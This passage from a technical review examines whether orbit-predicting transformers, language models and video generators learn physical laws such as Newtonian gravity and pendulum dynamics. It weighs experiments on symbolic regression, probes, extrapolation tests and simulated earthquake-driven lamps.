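The symbolic regression test is much more open to criticism. Planet masses in that test ranged over a factor of 10,000, so a large part of the variation in force came from masses the network could not observe. Vafa and colleagues gave the network some help by adding two labelled points from every test system to the training set. One labelled force is enough to calculate GmM for a system, after which only 1/r² changes. But the labels weren't part of the input, so the network would have had to memorise a separate constant for each of 1,000 systems. The oracle received the masses directly,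 so its success shows that the regression software works, but not that a learner given only positions could have passed.

A missing planet mass can't explain the whole failure. A network that used Newton's law but guessed the planet's mass wrong would still predict forces that grow with the star's mass and fall with the square of the distance r, but three of the five formulas don't contain r.

An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer to answering the objection. The researchers trained another transformer on 10 million systems of two bodies with similar masses, each between 0.0001 and 0.01 solar masses, and measured positions from their common centre of mass. The masses do affect the paths in that setting, since a body twice as heavy as its partner stays half as far from the centre, and the total mass sets how fast the pair orbits. The researchers also made the probe easier by labelling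 two points in a sequence and testing on the rest of it. The network still did badly, and the regression returned F ∝ m₁/e^r. The force in this formula correctly grows with a mass and falls with distance, but between 10 and 20 AU it falls by a factor of about 22,000, while the true force falls by a factor of 4.

Even here, some of the masses are hard to infer from the orbits. If two bodies with a total of 0.01 solar masses are 20 AU apart, gravity bends their relative path by only about 0.045 AU, or about three bins, over about 500 weekly steps. A cleaner design would vary whether the data determine the law and keep everything else the same. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) describes a test world built to do this, though for AI agents that look for laws rather than for sequence predictors. Two bodies attract and repel each other according to a law that involves a hidden charge, and the designers can choose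 whether the law is identifiable.

### Force directions, which do not depend on mass

Scoring only the direction of the force also avoids the objection. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with about the same number of parameters and the same 7,000 bins on 100,000 single-planet systems, a hundredth of the earlier number. They fine-tuned each network on 25 force labels per orbit for the eight planets of the solar system, then measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force at 424 other points per orbit. A cosine of 1 means the directions match, and 0 means they are unrelated on average.

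Plain next-token training gave 0.337, and the best variant reached 0.544. That variant predicted each planet's movement relative to its star, and had an extra training loss that made the change in the network's internal representation of a planet predictable from the planet's movement. Better training therefore helps. But the correct force always points at the star, and neither network's predicted force reliably did.

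Christou and colleagues also tried reading acceleration from four of their networks with a linear probe, without changing the networks. The probe's error was about 0.99, on a scale where always answering "no acceleration" gives an error of 1.

The fine-tuning results come from only one pretraining run per variant. A modest cosine can be meaningless on an elongated orbit, because a planet spends most of its time at the far end, where the true force arrows all point roughly the same way. The researchers picked out one such case after inspecting 48 combinations. In it, a network trained on forces scored 0.373, and replacing all its predictions with their average raised the score to 0.388. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether any of these networks scales the strength of the force correctly with mass.

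### Language models on the same task

Unlike a transformer trained only on coordinates, large language models are trained on text that includes physics textbooks, so Vafa and colleagues tested three of them: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet in a simulated system, with the strength of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the strength at the rest. The prompt addressed the model as a physics expert and placed the Sun at the origin, but it labelled the force values "outcomes" and didn't mention force. The researchers repeated this for five systems.

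This test is fairer about mass, because the prompt includes the known values. In the paper's example, the outcome is 2.9077 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) and 2.9093 × 10⁻⁵ when it is at (−26.04, −7.08). Multiplying each outcome by the squared distance from the Sun gives 0.02118 and 0.02119. Anyone who tries an inverse-square law can therefore fill in the whole table by dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance.

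Most of the models' predictions were poor. Symbolic regression on them gave F ∝ m₁ for o3 and Gemini, and F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude. Those formulas probably make the models look worse than they were. With only five systems, and a force that barely changes along some of the orbits, most of the variation is between systems, and a formula that includes a mass but no distance can capture much of it. The poor predictions are better evidence than the formulas, but they may partly reflect the models' failure to recognise what the outcomes were.

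All three models date from 2025 and are far behind current ones, and nobody appears to have published a direct repeat. The closest test is *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark in which language-model agents have to work out the laws of invented worlds. In one of its worlds, gravity falls with 1/r instead of 1/r², and a constant push also accelerates everything northwards. One agent found the 1/r force, derived it from the way field lines spread in two dimensions, and checked its strength against both the acceleration of a probe and the speed of a ring of orbiting bodies. It missed the northward push and got 4 out of 10 for its explanation. That is much better than guessing F ∝ m₁, but the agent was explicitly looking for a law, so this is little evidence about whether a network trained on prediction learns one.

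### Binned coordinates and the spatial map

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why the orbit transformer had failed, starting with its tokens. The original setup gives each of the 7,000 bins on an axis its own list of 768 numbers, initially random. The untrained network therefore treats neighbouring bins 3,500 and 3,501 as no more related than bins 1 and 7,000, and has to learn from the data that they are close together.

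The network learned the planet's x and y coordinates only partly. Liu and colleagues searched the earlier team's released network for directions in its 768 internal numbers that line up with x and y. The best fit for each had an R² of about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using these directions, it broke up into four fuzzy clumps, one for each quarter of the circle. They call this a deal breaker, because a network can't compute 1/r² without an accurate distance r.

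That conclusion is a bit strong. The network predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, so it must be able to use coordinates precisely somewhere. Each token identifies its bin exactly, and later layers may recover distances in a way that a linear fit to the first layer misses. Liu and colleagues grant that the map could be stored non-linearly. But the poor map is a plausible reason why fine-tuning on a few force labels went so badly, because a network that has to learn separately what to do in each part of space can't learn much from a handful of labelled points.

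They studied how the map forms on a simpler problem, a point that moves back and forth along a line. The shortfall of the map from perfect, 1 − R², followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Halving the number of bins cuts the shortfall by a factor of about 2.5, and doubling the data cuts it by about 2.2. Larger embeddings hardly helped beyond about eight numbers per bin. With 7,000 bins, the gains from more data also slowed down at large scale, and cutting the bins to 128 was far more effective. But on the original axis, each of 128 bins would be 0.78 AU wide, about the width of Mercury's whole orbit.

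The alternative is to drop the bins and feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that the map is in the input from the start. The earlier team found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that accumulate as the network feeds its predictions back in, until the planet falls into the Sun or flies off. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while still requiring the correct next position, which teaches the network to correct for slightly wrong inputs. With a well-chosen amount of noise, continuous inputs performed better than bins at every size of training set. Without noise, they performed worse than bins when the training set was large, as it was in the original study.

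### A context of two positions or a hundred

Fixing the map did not produce Newton's law. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on elliptical orbits around a star, with GM fixed at 1 and a time step of Δt = 0.2 between positions. They varied the context length, which is the number of past positions the network can use, and fitted linear probes for two sets of quantities. The first set was the force's magnitude and its x and y components. The second described the ellipse by its semi-major and semi-minor axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points to the planet's closest approach and is longer for more elongated orbits.

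| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Between the two extremes, the change was gradual. They describe the short-context network as Newtonian and the long-context network as Keplerian.

Both networks receive enough information to work out the force and the ellipse. With GM fixed, the force depends only on the planet's current position, which is the last input to either network. The last two positions determine the planet's velocity, and with it the whole ellipse. So the probes measure which quantities a network works out and keeps in a simple form. An R² of 0.9 is less impressive than it looks, because the x component of the force always has the opposite sign to x, which lets a probe partly predict the force from position alone.

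### Working out the next position from the last two

The reason a two-position network needs the force is a piece of school calculus. Write r(t) for the planet's position, and expand the next and the previous position around the present one:

r(t+Δt) = r + Δt·v + ½Δt²·a + …

r(t−Δt) = r − Δt·v + ½Δt²·a − …

Here v is the velocity and a the acceleration. When we add the two lines, the velocity cancels. Newton's law gives a = −GM·r/|r|³, so

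r(t+Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) − Δt²·GM·r(t)/|r(t)|³

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the star.

With GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves 0.2 radians per step, so an orbit takes about 31 steps. If the planet is now at (1, 0), it was at (cos 0.2, −sin 0.2) = (0.98007, −0.19867) one step ago and will be at (0.98007, 0.19867) one step from now.

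| Rule | Predicted x | Predicted y | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line: 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) | 1.01993 | 0.19867 | 0.03987 |
| Straight line plus gravity | 0.97993 | 0.19867 | 0.00013 |
| True position | 0.98007 | 0.19867 | |

Including gravity changes the prediction by 0.04 and makes the error 300 times smaller. The rest of the formula is a weighted sum of the inputs, which a network can produce with very little computation, so a network given only two positions has little to compute apart from the force.

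The formula also makes the probe result less surprising. Rearranged, it gives the force per unit of mass as approximately [r(t+Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t−Δt)]/Δt². For the orbit above this is −0.997, against a true value of −1. A linear probe could therefore read the x and y components of the force from any network that holds the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next. So the R² of 0.999 for those components may reflect little more than accurate prediction. The strength of the force is better evidence, because no weighted sum of positions gives 1/r².

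### Why the training loss does not favour Newton

Liu and colleagues found that networks with longer contexts made more accurate forecasts, which they attribute to noise. Suppose every recorded position is off by about 0.01 in a random direction. The two-position formula doubles the error in the current position and adds the error in the previous one, for a typical error of √5 × 0.01, or about 0.022. That is more than half the size of the gravity term. An ellipse fit estimates only four numbers (the ellipse's size, elongation and orientation, and the planet's position on it) from 100 positions, or 200 coordinates, so the errors mostly average out. The typical error for a point on the fitted stretch is about 0.01 × √(4/200), or 0.0014.

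Small errors also build up over a rollout. If we start the formula from two exact positions and apply it 50 times, the planet ends up about 0.07 ahead of its true position, roughly 500 times the error of a single step. A trained network can improve on the formula, because with GM fixed the last two positions determine the next one exactly. But it still has to work out the velocity at every step from two predicted positions.

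A long context was even more useful with the data in the original study. For Earth and a step of one week, the gravity term Δt²·GM/r² is 0.0145 AU, almost exactly the width of one bin. For Jupiter it is 27 times smaller, too small to detect with these bins unless the network combines many positions. With a step of six months, Earth is on the far side of the Sun by the next observation, and the formula would put it nearly 6 AU from its true position. Continuing a fitted ellipse works in all of these cases.

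Training a network only to forecast orbits therefore favors fitting ellipses. More data of the same kind wouldn't change this, because both methods agree on perfect data and the ellipse does better on imperfect data. The lay summary of *From Kepler to Newton* credits the improvement to simple assumptions built into the training, not to more data or larger models, and says that such assumptions need not contain much knowledge of the law. But limiting the network to two positions supplies a large part of Newtonian mechanics, because it amounts to telling the network that what happens next depends only on position and velocity.

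The limit also works only because every star in the data has the same mass. If the planet in the example above had the same two positions but a star twice as heavy, its next x coordinate would be about 0.940 instead of 0.980. Distinguishing the two cases takes at least three positions, so a two-position network could not have told stars of different mass apart in the original study, where masses differed by up to a factor of 10. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would generalise far beyond its training data, while one that fits curves would not. They did not test either network on a star of a different mass, which would be the obvious first test.

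## Video generators tested on simulated mechanics

The orbit transformers received a planet's coordinates as input, but a video generator receives only pixels, so it has to infer the positions and speeds of objects before it can apply any law to them. Ordinary footage is a poor test of this because quantities such as the mass of a ball or the friction of the floor are unknown. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for using a physics simulator instead in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*

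In a simulator, researchers choose the masses, speeds and gravity, compute the motion, and draw the video from it. They can then compare a generated clip with the true motion to within a fraction of a pixel, and they can decide exactly which speeds or sizes to leave out of the training videos. They can also run the same scene twice with one change, such as when an earthquake stops, to find out what would have happened, which real footage cannot show. If they train the generator from scratch on these videos, they know that its training data did not include the test cases. The drawback is that the scenes are very simple.

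### Moving balls on a plain background

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known test of this kind. Its videos, made with a 2D physics engine, show one or two coloured balls in a square world 10 units wide. In the first of three tasks, a ball crosses the picture at constant speed. In the second, two balls of different sizes and speeds collide head-on and bounce apart without losing energy. In the third, a ball with some sideways speed falls under gravity.

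All the balls have the same density, so a ball's size gives its mass, and gravity never changes. The first three frames show each ball's size and speed, so they contain everything a model needs for a correct prediction, whereas the orbit experiments did not show the planet's mass.

Kang and colleagues trained video diffusion models patterned on Sora, with between 22.5 and 310 million parameters, on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos per task. Each video had 32 frames and lasted 3.2 seconds. The models received the first three frames and generated the rest. The training videos contained balls with radii from 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds from 1 to 4. The out-of-distribution tests changed the radii to 0.3–0.6 or 1.5–2.0, the speeds to 0–0.8 or 4.5–6.0, or both.

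To score a generated video, a program found each ball by averaging the positions of its coloured pixels, worked out its speed from frame to frame, and averaged the difference from the true speed. Even on the true videos, this method gives an error of 0.010 for uniform motion. Compressing a true video and decoding it again raises the error only to 0.0105, so the compression isn't what limits the models.

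### Errors inside and outside the training range

Within the training range, larger models and more data both reduced the error. On uniform motion, the smallest model with the least data had an error of 0.022, while the 310-million-parameter model with 3 million videos had an error of 0.012, close to the limit of the measurement. A steady error of 0.012 would put the ball about 0.035 units out of place by the end of the clip, less than half a pixel.

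Outside the range, the same large model had an error of 0.427, about 35 times its error inside the range and enough to misplace the ball by an eighth of the picture's width. Adding data or parameters didn't fix this. The 89.5-million-parameter model had out-of-range errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as the data grew a hundredfold, and a 456-million-parameter model did no better.

| Uniform motion | Error in range | Error out of range |
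|---|---|---|
| True videos, measured the same way | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 89.5 million parameters, from scratch | 0.014 | 0.358 |
| 310 million parameters, from scratch | 0.012 | 0.427 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, fine-tuned | 0.051 | 0.908 |

The last row shows a test of whether the lack of pretraining caused the problem. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, an open generator pretrained on internet video, for 300,000 steps on the same task, and it did worse both in range and out of range. They blame the large difference between internet footage and coloured balls on a plain background.

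Some models also received the collision's starting state directly, either as numbers or as a sentence. This made no difference within the training range. Outside that range, the numbers made the errors slightly larger and the sentences made them much larger. So the models' inability to see how fast the balls were going doesn't fully explain their errors.

*Learning How the World Evolves* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the testbed with five tasks and found the same failure. On uniform motion, the standard diffusion model's position error rose from 0.081 in range to 0.705 out of range, while the error of a model with a built-in step that integrates the motion stayed at about 0.045.

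Gaps inside the training range cause fewer problems than values beyond its edge. Kang and colleagues trained models on balls with speeds of 1.0–1.25 and 3.75–4.0, with none in between. When the first frames showed a ball at a middle speed, the generated ball sped up or slowed down towards one of the two groups. Narrowing the gap fixed most of these cases, as did restoring part of the missing range without adding videos. For collisions, they left square holes in the training grid of the two balls' starting speeds. The model did well in holes surrounded by training data and badly beyond the outer edge of the grid.

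A good curve fit behaves this way. It can be very accurate between nearby data points without containing the rule that produced them, and its errors grow farther from the data. A model that had learned constant speed as a rule, one of the simplest rules in mechanics, would not need training examples at the middle speeds.

### New combinations of familiar objects

A scene can also be new because it combines familiar objects for the first time. To test this, Kang and colleagues used PHYRE, a 2D simulator in which objects fall, hit each other and tip over. Each scene had a red ball and four of eight other types of object, such as a jar, a bar or a standing stick, which allows 70 sets. They made 100,000 videos per set, trained models on up to 60 sets, and kept ten for testing. Ten people judged, by first impression, whether each generated video broke the laws of physics.

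| Training sets | Training videos | Parameters | Judged abnormal, familiar sets | Judged abnormal, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 456 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 456 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 456 million | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | 6 million | 89.5 million | 3% | 24% |

This is the only test in which scaling clearly worked outside the training data, and Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should add more varied combinations, not just more videos. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of variety and quantity, because the number of videos grew along with the number of sets. But with the smallest amount of data, the models were already at 3% on familiar sets, so a shortage of videos is unlikely to explain the 67% on unfamiliar ones.

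The test sets also closely resembled some of the training sets. Each test set has 16 neighbours that differ from it by one object. At most nine of those can be among the other test sets, so at least seven were among the 60 training sets. The judging was also lenient, and some videos passed because they looked reasonable even though they ended differently from the simulation.

The result for six sets is the most informative about laws, because Kang and colleagues chose those six so that every pair of object types met somewhere in the training videos. Objects in a simulation like this push on each other in pairs, so a model that had learned how pairs collide would have had what it needed for all 70 sets. Yet two thirds of the videos of new sets from the model trained on those six looked wrong. Typically, a ball vanished, a rigid bar broke during contact and then rejoined, or a ball jumped from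 one place to another.

### Copying the nearest training case

Kang and colleagues concluded that when a case is outside the training range, the models imitate the closest training example. The clearest evidence is a test with slow balls. They trained one model on videos of balls moving from left to right at speeds of 2.5 to 4, and another on the same videos plus their mirror images. Then they gave both models the first frames of videos in which balls moved at speeds of 1 to 2.5. The first model sped the balls up. The second sometimes made a ball reverse direction right after the given frames.

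A slow ball moves only about 2.5 pixels over the three frames the model receives, so those frames look a lot like the start of a clip of a ball moving the other way. That is probably why the mirrored clips were among the nearest cases.

They then looked at which features decide what counts as near. They trained a model on, say, red balls and blue squares, and tested it on a blue ball and a red square. After the given frames, the blue ball turned into a blue square, and the red square turned into a red ball. This happened in all 1,400 test cases, so colour beat shape. They did the same for the other pairs of features and found this order:

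colour > size > velocity > shape

For example, a model trained on fast blue balls and slow red ones made a slow blue ball move much faster than its first frames showed. When all the balls were red, the model got the speeds right, so the conflict with colour caused the error. The order is not always strict, though. With a continuous range of values, models combined size and velocity quite well, and a clear preference for size appeared only at the extremes.

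Kang and colleagues think the order depends on how many pixels each change affects. Changing a ball's colour changes nearly every pixel in it, while changing its shape to a square changes only the corners. If the model makes the change that affects the fewest pixels and still produces a familiar scene, it will keep the colour and change the shape. They tested this with a blue ball and a red ring, because turning a ring into a ball means filling in the middle, which changes many pixels. The preference for colour disappeared, and a red ring could turn into either a red ball or a blue ring.

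"Objects keep the shape they start with" and "red things are balls" both predict every training video perfectly, but the tests count only the first rule as correct. Training on prediction leads a model to that rule only if its inductive bias favours it. The experiments show that these models are instead biased towards producing familiar images, even when an object has to change shape to match them. This makes them less likely to learn physical laws without varied data.

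Video generators behave similarly with real footage. Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming in Distribution*, collected 1,487 clips of accidents, such as a child stumbling while running, and cut each one off just before the accident became unavoidable. When existing generators continued the clips without any hint in the prompt, they tended to return the scene to a routine action.

### A lamp hanging from a shaken ceiling

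In November 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues reported a much more favourable result in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, which tested whether video generators can learn how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling.

They built the training set in four steps.

1. They took 91 recorded earthquakes and computed how the floors of 15 model buildings would move in response.
2. They kept the strongest 12 seconds of each movement and used it to shake a ceiling from side to side.
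3. They computed the swing of a lamp that starts at rest, using lamps of eight shapes and five lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres.
4. They drew each result from a fixed side view on a black background, in which one pixel is 20.4 mm wide.

This gave 5,206 videos. Each one obeys the equation of a pendulum with a moving support:

θ̈ + 2ζωₙ·θ̇ + ωₙ²·sin θ = −(ü/L)·cos θ

Here θ is the angle of the rod from the vertical, θ̇ is how fast the angle changes, and θ̈ is how fast θ̇ changes. The second term is friction, which is very weak because ζ is 0.005. The third is gravity pulling the lamp back towards the vertical. On the right, ü is the acceleration of the ceiling, which drives the swing. L is the length of the simple pendulum that would swing with the same period as the lamp, and ωₙ² = g/L, where g is the acceleration of gravity. This gives the training lamps periods of about 1.8 to 2.5 seconds.

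Li and colleagues then adapted six pretrained generators: Wan, Hunyuan, Helios, Cosmos, Kandinsky and SANA. They froze the original weights and trained only small additions, using the ordinary flow-matching loss. The loss had no term for the pendulum equation, but it weighted foreground errors more than twice as heavily as background errors.

Each generator received the first frame, a video of the moving ceiling with the lamp hidden, the ceiling's position as a list of numbers, 120 per second, and the lamp's length as a number. It produced the 12-second clip in six 2-second pieces, starting each piece after the first from the previous one. A push early in the clip can therefore affect later motion only through what is visible in the previous piece.

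The 400 unseen test cases had new earthquakes, new buildings, lengths from 0.70 to 1.76 metres, and objects other than lamps, such as a birdcage. Wan's horizontal error averaged 18.7 mm, less than one pixel.

### Resonance, the arc and the slower large swing

A generator can have a low average error even if its physics is wrong, because small swings make up most of the motion and a simplified equation describes those almost perfectly. Li and colleagues therefore split the pendulum's behaviour into three tiers, each of which appears only if the model includes finer detail than the previous tier requires.

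For small angles θ, sin θ is almost equal to θ, so the pendulum's equation becomes approximately linear. The pendulum then follows a slowly moving ceiling, swings widely when the ceiling shakes at the pendulum's own frequency (resonance), and stays nearly still when the shaking is much faster. All six generators reproduced all three behaviors, with errors of 0.1% to 6% at resonance.

**The arc.** The ceiling moves only sideways, so the lamp can rise only because a rigid rod keeps it on a circle. If the lamp is a distance D from the pivot and x to the side of it, it rises by

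z = D − √(D² − x²) ≈ x²/2D

With a 1-metre rod, the lamp rises 15 mm, less than one pixel, at an angle of 10° and 134 mm at 30°. It rises at both ends of the swing, so it goes up and down twice per swing. All six generators got the timing of the rise right, and all but SANA got its size roughly right.

**Softening.** Gravity's pull back to the vertical grows with sin θ, which grows more slowly than θ. Wide swings therefore take longer than narrow ones. If T₀ is the period of a very small swing and θ₀ is the largest angle, in radians, the period is

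T ≈ T₀·(1 + θ₀²/16)

A 60° swing takes 7.1% longer than a 10° swing, once the smaller terms that this formula omits are included. In 12 seconds, a lamp with a 2-second period falls about 0.4 of a swing behind a linear pendulum. To measure this, Li and colleagues released the lamp from different angles without shaking it, so that nothing outside the generator could set the period.

| Generator | Horizontal error | Resonance | Arc | Softening, after 2 s of video | Softening, from one frame |
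|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan | 18.7 mm | yes | yes | yes | yes, in 3 of 4 random seeds |
| Hunyuan | 22.3 mm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Helios | 24.3 mm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cosmos | 24.9 mm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kandinsky | 25.7 mm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SANA | 62.0 mm | yes | no | no | no |

Softening is the most impressive of the three because there is so little of it in the training videos. The difference from a linear pendulum's motion accounts for 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement, compared with 5.8% for the rise along the arc, and training minimises squared error.

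The 0.74% is an average, though, and most of the signal comes from the 1% of 2-second windows in which the lamp swings past 45°. With six windows per video, that is around 300 windows out of 31,000, and the effect is easy to see in them. So the generators learned from only a few hundred clear examples rather than from a faint trace in every video.

The generators also didn't copy the period from the video they received. Li and colleagues replaced the 2 seconds of true swing with a false swing that followed the linear equation and ended in the same frame. Copying would have removed the softening, but most of it remained.

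### Law, state and propagation

The last two columns of the table differ a lot because of the starting information, not the physics. When Li and colleagues gave Hunyuan a single picture of a lamp tilted at 60°, the lamp stayed motionless, as if there were no gravity. When they gave it 2 seconds of a true swing ending in the same pose, the lamp swung, and its period correctly grew with the size of the swing.

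They conclude that a generator can fail in three separate ways. It can lack the law, meaning the rule for how the motion changes. It can have the law but start from the wrong state, with an error in the lamp's position, speed or natural period. Or it can start correctly but lose the state as the video continues, which they call a failure of propagation. A single score for the whole video does not distinguish these failures.

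A single frame at 45° or 60° doesn't show the lamp's speed, so the generator has to treat the lamp as at rest and about to fall. Wan usually did this, and even its damping was nearly right, at 0.0053 instead of 0.005. The lamps of Hunyuan and Helios never moved when released from 60°. Some of the other generators' lamps swung more and more widely, which no lamp can do without a push. From 10° and 20°, the lamps of all six generators swung almost every time.

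The lamp may instead have frozen because Hunyuan learned a rule for first frames. In the training videos, the first frame always showed a lamp at rest, and a lamp at rest under a still ceiling stays still. Learning such a rule would be the same nearest-case copying that Kang and colleagues found, and it would mean that Hunyuan doesn't have one law that it applies to any state it receives. The result with 2 seconds of video shows only that Hunyuan has a rule that works in its usual conditions.

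The natural period of the generated swings depended on the picture and hardly at all on the numbers supplied. Li and colleagues tested this by giving the generators the wrong length. Switching from the short lamp's numbers to the long lamp's should have changed the period by 17%, but the natural period of Wan's swing changed by a median of 0.31%. With the wrong length, the pendulum equation's error rose from 11.5 mm to between 175 and 214 mm, while Wan's was 38 or 39 mm. When two or three different objects hung in the same picture, each swung at about its own rate, though every training video had only one object.

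Most of the remaining error was carried forward from mistakes in earlier generated frames. Replacing the last 2 seconds of a generator's own video with the true frames at every step removed 61% to 76% of its later error. Freezing those 2 seconds at their last frame made the error about ten times larger, which shows that the generators use the motion in them. Delaying the true frames by only a twelfth of a second made five of the six generators do worse than they did with their own output.

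*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports that models trained on pixels struggle to recover velocity, and that supplying the velocity improves their predictions but still leaves them worse than models given the full state. This offers some support for treating state as a separate problem.

### Changed earthquakes, a photograph and a missed impact

The study's best test of cause and effect changes the earthquake partway through the video. In 24 unseen cases, Li and colleagues let the video run for 6 seconds and then halved the shaking, switched to a different earthquake, or stopped the shaking, which gave 63 altered versions. No training video contained such an abrupt change. The simulator computed the true motion for every version, so they could compare the change in the generated motion with the true change.

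Wan followed 60 of the 63 edits accurately, four other generators followed 53 to 63, and SANA followed 27. A generator that ignored the edits would have scored zero.

This tests the second rung of Pearl's ladder, intervention. The generators could learn this from video because the shaking doesn't depend on anything else in the scene, unlike a driver's braking in dashcam footage. Each of the 5,206 videos is in effect an experiment in which someone pushed the ceiling and recorded how the lamp moved.

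Li and colleagues also gave Wan a photograph of a real lamp, without any further training. In the generated videos, the lamp swung under six unseen earthquakes with the timing of a pendulum 1.44 to 1.63 metres long, compared with the 1.41 to 1.57 metres they estimated from the photograph. Without shaking, it hung nearly still. This shows that Wan's training carried over to a new kind of picture. It is weaker evidence about real lamps, because nobody shook the real one. The length estimate also assumes that a pixel in the photograph represents 20.4 mm, as in the training videos, but the lamp's size can't be determined from the photograph alone.

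The clearest failure involved impacts. Li and colleagues trained one version of Wan on three systems: the lamp, a double pendulum, and a block that rocks on a shaking floor. The generated block lifted off at the right time, and wide rocking correctly took longer than narrow rocking. But a real block loses some of its speed each time it hits the floor, and the generated block lost only 31% of the correct amount. The compression preserves the full speed loss when it encodes a true video, so the information is available to the generator. Giving the generator true frames to continue from lowered its overall error by about a fifth, but the impacts were still less than half as strong as they should have been.

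Li and colleagues suggest that training has little chance to correct errors in an impact because the impact is over almost at once, whereas softening affects every swing. Kang and colleagues also saw bars break and balls vanish at the moment of contact.

### Models trained from scratch on the lamp videos

The generators had been trained on huge amounts of video before they were trained on the lamp videos. To test how much this pretraining mattered, Li and colleagues trained two small models on the same 5,206 videos without starting from a pretrained generator. One was a scaled-down Wan, and the other was a network that outputs a single best prediction. Both used Wan's pretrained compression.

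Both models fitted the videos better than the pretrained Wan did, with errors about half as large on 120 validation cases. Given 2 seconds of video, both also reproduced softening. So they could learn the pendulum's behaviour from the lamp videos without pretraining.

They did much worse on anything unfamiliar, so choosing a model by validation error alone would have led to the wrong choice. Starting from a single frame at 45° or 60°, neither could keep the lamp's shape. Given three objects, both merged them into one in the middle, where the lamp always was in training. For lamps shorter or longer than any in training, the swing matched a length outside the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 cases, compared with all 36 for the pretrained Wan.

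### Do the two studies conflict?

Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling isn't enough for video generators to discover physical laws, while Li and colleagues conclude that generators learn such laws from prediction alone. Both can be right because the experiments differ in nearly every respect.

| | Kang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | None, except for one test with Stable Video Diffusion | Six pretrained generators, and two models without |
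| Training videos | Up to 3 million per task | 5,206 |
| Inputs | First three frames | First frame and the motion of the ceiling |
| Hardest extrapolation | Speeds down to 0 and up to 50% above the training range | Lengths 14% below and 17% above the training range |
| What they measured | Average error in speed | Separate tests for each part of the law |

The lamp study required much less extrapolation than Kang and colleagues' study, in which the fastest balls were 50% faster than any in training. A pendulum's period depends on the square root of its length, so the shortest and longest test lamps had periods only 7% and 8% outside the training range. Even a curve fit might do reasonably well on them. Softening isn't far outside the range either, since some training lamps swung past 45°.

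Without pretraining, the lamp models defaulted to cases like those in their training data, much as Kang and colleagues' models did. The lengths implied by the swings they generated usually stayed within the training range, and their three objects turned into the one from training.

The studies disagree about whether pretraining helps. Stable Video Diffusion did worse than a model trained from scratch, while on new scenes the pretrained generators of 2026 did much better than one. The newer generators are stronger, and Li and colleagues kept their original weights frozen, which would preserve what they had already learned. Stable Video Diffusion also did poorly inside the training range, which suggests that its fine-tuning hadn't gone well in general. Adapting Wan to the coloured balls in the same way and testing it on a ball at speed 6 would settle this, but neither group did so.

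Supplying the action as an input doesn't by itself explain the difference. In *ACWM-Phys*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models from scratch on eight simulated tasks, such as pushing a rope and pouring water, and gave each model the robot's actions. They then changed each task, for example by altering the length of the rope or the number of sand particles. The table shows the error on moving parts of the picture, multiplied by 1,000.

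| Task | Error in range | Error out of range |
|---|---|---|
| Push cubes | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| Two-link arm | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| Pour water | 11.8 | 14.2 |
| Stack cubes | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| Push sand | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Push a rope | 2.6 | 12.9 |
| Move a cloth | 63.7 | 93.7 |
| Seven-joint robot arm | 13.5 | 53.8 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that models generalize well on simple geometric tasks but not on tasks with complicated arms or deforming cloth. The rope task doesn't quite fit this pattern, since its error grew fivefold even though the pusher moves in only two directions. Their scores compare pixels, so they don't identify which part of the physics went wrong. In some of the out-of-range pouring videos, part of the water disappeared.

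### What the simulator supplied

In both studies, a simulator supplied the physics through the training videos. Kang and colleagues used a physics engine to compute every bounce, and Li and colleagues' lamps all follow one equation with the same gravity and friction. Wan's damping of 0.0053 is close to 0.005 because every training lamp had a damping of 0.005. A generator trained on film of real lamps would have to handle varying friction, moving cameras and draughts.

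The lamp study's simulator also gave the generators the ceiling's movement, so they never had to work out from the picture that something was shaking the lamp. Internet videos don't come with such a record. If somebody films a lamp during an earthquake with a handheld phone, the camera shakes too, and a model would have to separate that shaking from the ceiling's motion before it could learn anything about pendulums.

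Li and colleagues didn't need to write the pendulum equation into the loss. Engineers can teach a generator a good deal of mechanics by showing it a few thousand correct videos. But the generators didn't have that knowledge in a usable form beforehand. Li and colleagues tested all six on 60 cases before the lamp training, and none produced a single normal swing.

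## How well released video generators follow physics in real scenes

Researchers could compute the right answer when they tested generators on coloured balls and swinging lamps. Tests on real scenes need another reference, usually a film of what happened.

### Physics-IQ: continuing a filmed experiment

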